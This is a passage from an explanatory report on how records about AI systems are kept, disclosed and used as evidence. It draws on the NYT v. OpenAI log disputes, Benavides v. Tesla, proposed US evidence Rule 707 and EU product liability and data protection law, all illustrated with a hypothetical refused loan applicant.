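The finished texts are not freely available on the standards bodies' websites. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists its version of EN 18286 from €149.80. A bank can easily afford that price, but a refused applicant may not want to pay it to find out what the provider should have done. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest requires the disclosure of harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The Commission considers that the ruling applies to a standard only once the EU has cited it. The European Ombudsman noted in a letter during the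 inquiry that the court did not decide whether the public can also see minutes and lists of participants.

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standards that includes requirements on transparency, inclusiveness and access, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on it before the rules change.

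### Can one record satisfy several regulators?

Companies would like to write one report and send it everywhere. The main requirements overlap, but not enough for that:

| Field | EU technical documentation | EU Model Report | SB 53 model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk | Frontier model |
| Main reader | National authority, on request | AI Office, around release | Public |
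| Intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test results | Full reports, dated and signed | Results with random examples | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Outside testers | No separate field | Their reports, or why there are none | How far they were involved |
| Training data | Sources, selection and cleaning | General description | No |
| Accuracy for particular groups | Yes | No | No |

A frontier developer could reuse much of its Model Report in California, where the law accepts the required information as part of a longer document. The developer would mainly have to remove what the public shouldn't see. But neither the Model Report nor the California version could replace the loan assistant's technical documentation, because both describe a model and leave out the payslip reader, the bank's applicants and the risk of a wrongful refusal.

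The same word can also mean different things under different rules. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, could serve for the AI Act's quality management requirement. It decided against this, partly because "risk" in the standard mostly means risk to an organisation's objectives, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. For example, a wrongful refusal might barely affect the bank's objectives but leave the applicant without a home.

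Some European rules already let companies reuse records. A bank can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it in its rights assessment, and a bank that makes its own AI system can keep the technical documentation with its other regulatory files. Companies could go further by storing facts that don't depend on the law, such as version numbers, test settings and individual results, in one shared record and writing a separate conclusion for each regulator. If someone found an error in the test, the company could correct the shared record once and see which conclusions it had to change.

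## Using the records in court

A regulator can fine a provider, but an injured person who wants compensation usually has to sue. A record helps in the lawsuit only if somebody kept it, the other side hands it over and the judge admits it as evidence. Even then, it may prove less than it seems to. These stages are easiest to follow in American courts, because many of the best-known disputes over AI records are there and the parties have unusually strong powers to demand documents.

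### Keeping the evidence

Under US federal law, a company has to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Lawyers call the instruction to stop routine deletion a litigation hold. A bank that normally deletes its logs after six months would have to keep the entries about anyone who threatens to sue.

The duty to preserve evidence is much harder to apply to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. The newspaper argues, in part, that ChatGPT reproduces the articles in its answers. The best evidence for this is in the logs of those answers, but OpenAI was deleting many of the logs.

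Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". But Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Many others surely delete chats because they discussed their health or marriage.

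OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October, but the company had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

In Europe, the refused loan applicant has a simpler option. Article 18 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people require a company to keep their personal data if they need it for a legal claim, even when the company no longer needs it. The applicant should send that request with the first complaint, before the six months run out.

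### Handing it over

In discovery, the American form of disclosure, each side can demand material relevant to a claim or defence, as long as the effort is proportionate to the case. The other side can't refuse just because the material is confidential, although the judge can limit who sees it.

The news companies first asked for a sample of 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI proposed 20 million, with identifying details removed, but later objected to handing those over. OpenAI (2025) argued that the conversations were private and that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the claims. It wanted to search for the relevant ones itself. Stein rejected this in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

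If OpenAI's percentage is right, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were relevant, which is a lot of private material to hand over for so few. But a search by OpenAI would have found only conversations that matched its own search terms, and the other side could not have counted the relevant ones it missed.

OpenAI handed over the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed in January. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company began filtering out copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

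In their July motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the suit began, and kept deleting them after the order of May 2025. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs when it already had tools to do so. In its reply, OpenAI calls the motion an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The company says the dispute is about routine practices in a heavily fought lawsuit (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). No ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

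A small gap in the records can distort a large sample. News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had to replace over a million of the 20 million conversations because it had deleted the originals. Suppose the final sample contains 2,000 conversations with copied articles, a rate of 0.01%. If the rate was ten times higher in a million deleted conversations, they included 1,000 with copied articles, while their replacements, at the 0.01% rate, included only 100. The original sample would then have had 2,900, so replacing 5% of it would have left out almost a third of the conversations with copied articles. Nobody can check whether the deleted conversations had a higher rate.

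Federal Rule 37(e) covers lost electronic evidence. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as barring the company from relying on an incomplete sample. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can also tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, which is called an adverse inference. The news companies want both remedies.

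In November 2026, the main question of whether training on copyrighted works is fair use was before Stein, and the parties had asked for a ruling without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

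The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the Tesla had sent video and sensor data to the company's servers within minutes of the crash, then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it could not find the data. After a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, Tesla acknowledged that the data had been on its servers. The company called its handling of the data clumsy but denied hiding it.

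In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs' experts had used the recovered data to reconstruct what the car detected before the crash. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody knows whether the verdict would have been different without the data. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

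The deleted data was still recoverable from a chip in the wrecked car, but a person harmed by an online service has no such chip to examine.

### Getting the judge to admit it

A party that offers a record as evidence must first authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. The standard is low, because the judge only asks whether a reasonable jury could find the record genuine. For a computer log, a qualified person can usually sign a certificate instead of testifying, and a matching hash can authenticate a copy.

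The rule against hearsay may be the next obstacle. It generally excludes a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove that it is true. The business records exception admits such a statement if someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business, and nothing suggests it is untrustworthy.

Many American courts hold that purely automatic data is not hearsay at all, since no person made a statement. A single log can therefore need several different answers. If an American bank had refused the loan, the arguments might go like this:

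| Part of the record | What it should prove | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Page 4 unreadable", written by the software | The assistant skipped the page | Not hearsay; a certificate authenticates it |
| An employee's note, "Income confirmed by phone" | Somebody checked the income | Hearsay, but a business record if staff routinely write such notes |
| The bank's report on the refusal, written after the complaint | The assistant worked properly | Hearsay and hard for the bank to use, because it wrote the report for the dispute |
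| The assistant's conclusion, "Applicant cannot afford the loan" | The applicant could not afford it | An opinion whose reliability somebody has to establish |

The applicant could use the bank's report against the bank, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. The business-records exception therefore matters most to companies that want to rely on their own records.

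### Proposed Rule 707

American judges already check whether an expert witness uses reliable methods, including any AI tools. But this leaves a gap when nobody offers an expert. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

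Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert. The federal courts' committee on evidence rules published a first version for comment in August 2025. Some respondents saw no problem yet, while others, including the ACLU, said the problem was already occurring in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad.

The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. Judge Furman (2026), who chairs the committee, writes in his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the new version covers only AI and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output. In exceptional cases, other proof might be enough, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

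Under the draft's explanatory note, the judge would consider much of what AI records cover, including whether the training data represents the people in the case, whether anyone tested the system in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators had access to it. The judge would also review which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. A bank that offered its assistant's opinion of a self-employed applicant would have to explain why the outside test, which included only 25 self-employed people, was good enough, and it could not do so with a certificate that the printout was genuine.

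The rule would probably not apply to most log entries. For example, an entry offered to prove that the assistant recommended refusal at 09:14 does not express an opinion. But if an AI agent read a million log entries and charted the suspicious refusals, the chart could well need an expert, because such agents can miss data, as one did in METR's investigation.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In June 2026 the committee that supervises such proposals decided not to act on it for now, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The evidence committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials were slowly moving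 toward shelving their AI project.

Bellin proposes using hearsay law instead. The committee had doubted that hearsay rules would fit, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI. But the inability to cross-examine could equally be a reason to exclude the AI's output.

The committee is also holding back a draft rule on deepfakes. In a survey, only fifteen judges said they had dealt with the issue. Under the draft, a party who claims that a payslip, for example, is an AI forgery would need some evidence. The other side would then have to show that the payslip was more likely genuine than not, which is a higher standard than usual.

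### What a log or test score proves about one event

The outside tester found that 35% of the loan assistant's refusals were wrong. This does not mean that any particular refusal was wrong with a probability of 35%, because the log usually contains facts that change the odds. Suppose the assistant had skipped a page in 30% of wrong refusals but only 5% of correct ones. For an applicant with a skipped page, the probability becomes

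(0.35 × 0.30) / (0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.05) ≈ 76%

In most civil cases, American courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, so a 76% probability looks like enough. But the bank could reply that in October only 5% of its final refusals, made after staff checks, were wrong. With 5% instead of 35%, the same calculation gives 24%.

The result depends on the starting figure, and the log helps in choosing it. The 5% figure relies on careful staff checks, but this check took 42 seconds. The 35% figure is therefore probably the better guide here, though it comes from a test with different applicants.

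A judge would prefer more direct evidence to either figure. In the April 2028 case, 80 of the 165 refusals became recommended approvals when the authority reran them. If the court had only this total, each applicant would have a 48% chance of having been harmed, and all 165 could lose. If the total had been 90, the chance would be 55%, and all 165 could win, including 75 whom the missing page had not harmed. Each applicant therefore needs the result of their own rerun. Even that shows only what the assistant would have recommended, and the bank might have had another reason to refuse.

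Courts can also trust a computer record too much. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. They convicted hundreds of people who ran Post Office branches, many of them based on accounts from a system called Horizon. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had kept a log of the system's known errors, but the Post Office at first resisted disclosing it. A defendant who sees only the accounts can hardly show that the computer was wrong, so a court that admits an AI system's log should also ask for the system's error reports.

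Chatbot logs can show exactly what a user and a model wrote, but the parties to a lawsuit may still disagree about what the logs prove. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They had found months of ChatGPT conversations on their son's phone. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that the complaint quotes the conversations selectively. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

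Both counts could be accurate. The flags are evidence that OpenAI's systems had detected a danger, which bears on whether the company should have done more, but they don't show whether ChatGPT caused the death. The Raines had the conversations, but in another suit against OpenAI, filed in December 2025 over the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, her estate says the company refused to provide the son's full chat history.

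### Product liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to get such evidence and punishes companies for withholding it. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

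If an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous overdose, and the patient presents enough facts to make a claim against the manufacturer plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the pump's logs and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who reads the documents. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a long log of unexplained codes might not be enough.

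Several presumptions then help the patient:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
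| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the system is complex, but the claim is likely to be true | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these. Unlike the American adverse inference, the first does not depend on intent, so it applies even if the failure was merely careless.

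Disclosure covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a company might try to avoid the first presumption by never keeping logs. According to the directive's preamble, if the law requires a product to be able to log its operation and the product can't, the court can presume a defect under the second rule. But the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk AI systems does not begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

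The directive works through national laws, which EU countries had to pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. A claimant has to check the national law first, because people generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

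### The refused loan in court

This does not help the refused applicant, because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Under its preamble, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. A separate AI Liability Directive might have given such applicants access to evidence, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

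The applicant's best way to get the records is through data protection law. The EU's highest court explained the scope of that law in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result.

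The court ruled that a person in this position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

In the loan case, a good explanation could be quite short:

> The assistant recorded your monthly income as 1,450 euros because it could not read page 4 of your application. Our minimum is 1,800 euros. With the correct income of 1,950 euros, it would have recommended approval.

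The bank could write this only after finding the log entry and rerunning version 2.3. A general description of the assistant would not have revealed the missing page.

If a company says an explanation would expose a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the interest in secrecy against the interest in an explanation. National law can't give trade secrets priority in every case, so the provider's claim that its instructions to the assistant are secret wouldn't alone settle whether it has to disclose them.

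The bank might argue that the ruling does not apply, because an employee made the final decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The 42 seconds in the log would support a similar argument here. The applicant can also ask the bank to correct the income figure, but must prove actual damage to get compensation.

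The 60 applicants with foreign payslips could bring discrimination claims. EU law on ethnic discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and a much higher rate of wrong refusals could be such a fact. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled that EU law gave Galina Meister, a rejected job applicant, no right to see the employer's files, but that a refusal to provide any information could count as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. So the bank may not have to disclose its refusal rates, but keeping them secret could hurt its defence.

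### Does keeping records invite lawsuits?

Company lawyers can argue that detailed records create evidence against the company. A memo noting that the payslip reader fails on foreign alphabets is useful to engineers, but if the bank keeps refusing people, the memo is also proof that it knew. The dispute over ChatGPT's logs gives this argument some support. News Plaintiffs rely heavily on an internal OpenAI effort called Project Giraffe, which they say searched for their articles. A company that had never investigated would have had no such project to disclose.

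The argument is weaker for ordinary logs than for candid opinions. A company needs logs to repair its system, and logs can also clear the company of blame. If the applicant's income had in fact been 1,450 euros, the log would be the bank's best defence. Lawyers are more likely to discourage engineers from writing down what a failure means than to discourage logging.

There is some evidence that openness can reduce lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when care had been poor. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Other causes could explain part of the fall, because the study had no comparison hospital. The hospitals also paid for mistakes they admitted, which an AI company that publishes its errors might not do.

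Courts can draw adverse inferences against a company that destroys or withholds records. This remedy works poorly when the company never kept records, and it is expensive for victims to obtain. News Plaintiffs count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings before their request for sanctions. Someone refused a loan can't pay for that much litigation, as a newspaper can. Even a successful claimant gets a presumption instead of the facts, and the presumption doesn't show how many other people the system harmed.

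If the law requires every lender to log skipped pages, no lender puts itself at a disadvantage by doing so. But the law can't require frank memos in the same way, and a broad duty to keep records reduces privacy. The May 2025 order preserved deleted chats from people who had nothing to do with the newspapers, and some victims of AI systems will have sensitive conversations of their own in a company's archive.

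In US aviation, pilots can report mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the regulator, the FAA. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. It does little harm to victims, because an injured passenger can still sue.

A separate American law bars claimants from using the official accident board's reports in suits for damages. This lets investigators state causes without deciding who pays, but claimants lose what may be the most expert account of what went wrong. They can still use the underlying evidence and the investigators' factual findings. US patient safety law similarly keeps the analyses that hospitals share with safety organisations out of most lawsuits, but it does not protect the patient's medical record in this way.

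The same distinction would suit AI. A bank could send its analysis of the payslip failures to a protected register, where other banks would learn from it, while the log, the payslip and the test results stayed available to the courts. Companies would have to keep the analysis separate from these records, or they would soon start labelling ordinary test reports as protected analysis. Even if the bank separated them honestly, the applicant could prove that the assistant skipped page 4 but might never see the memo showing that the bank had known for months that this could happen.
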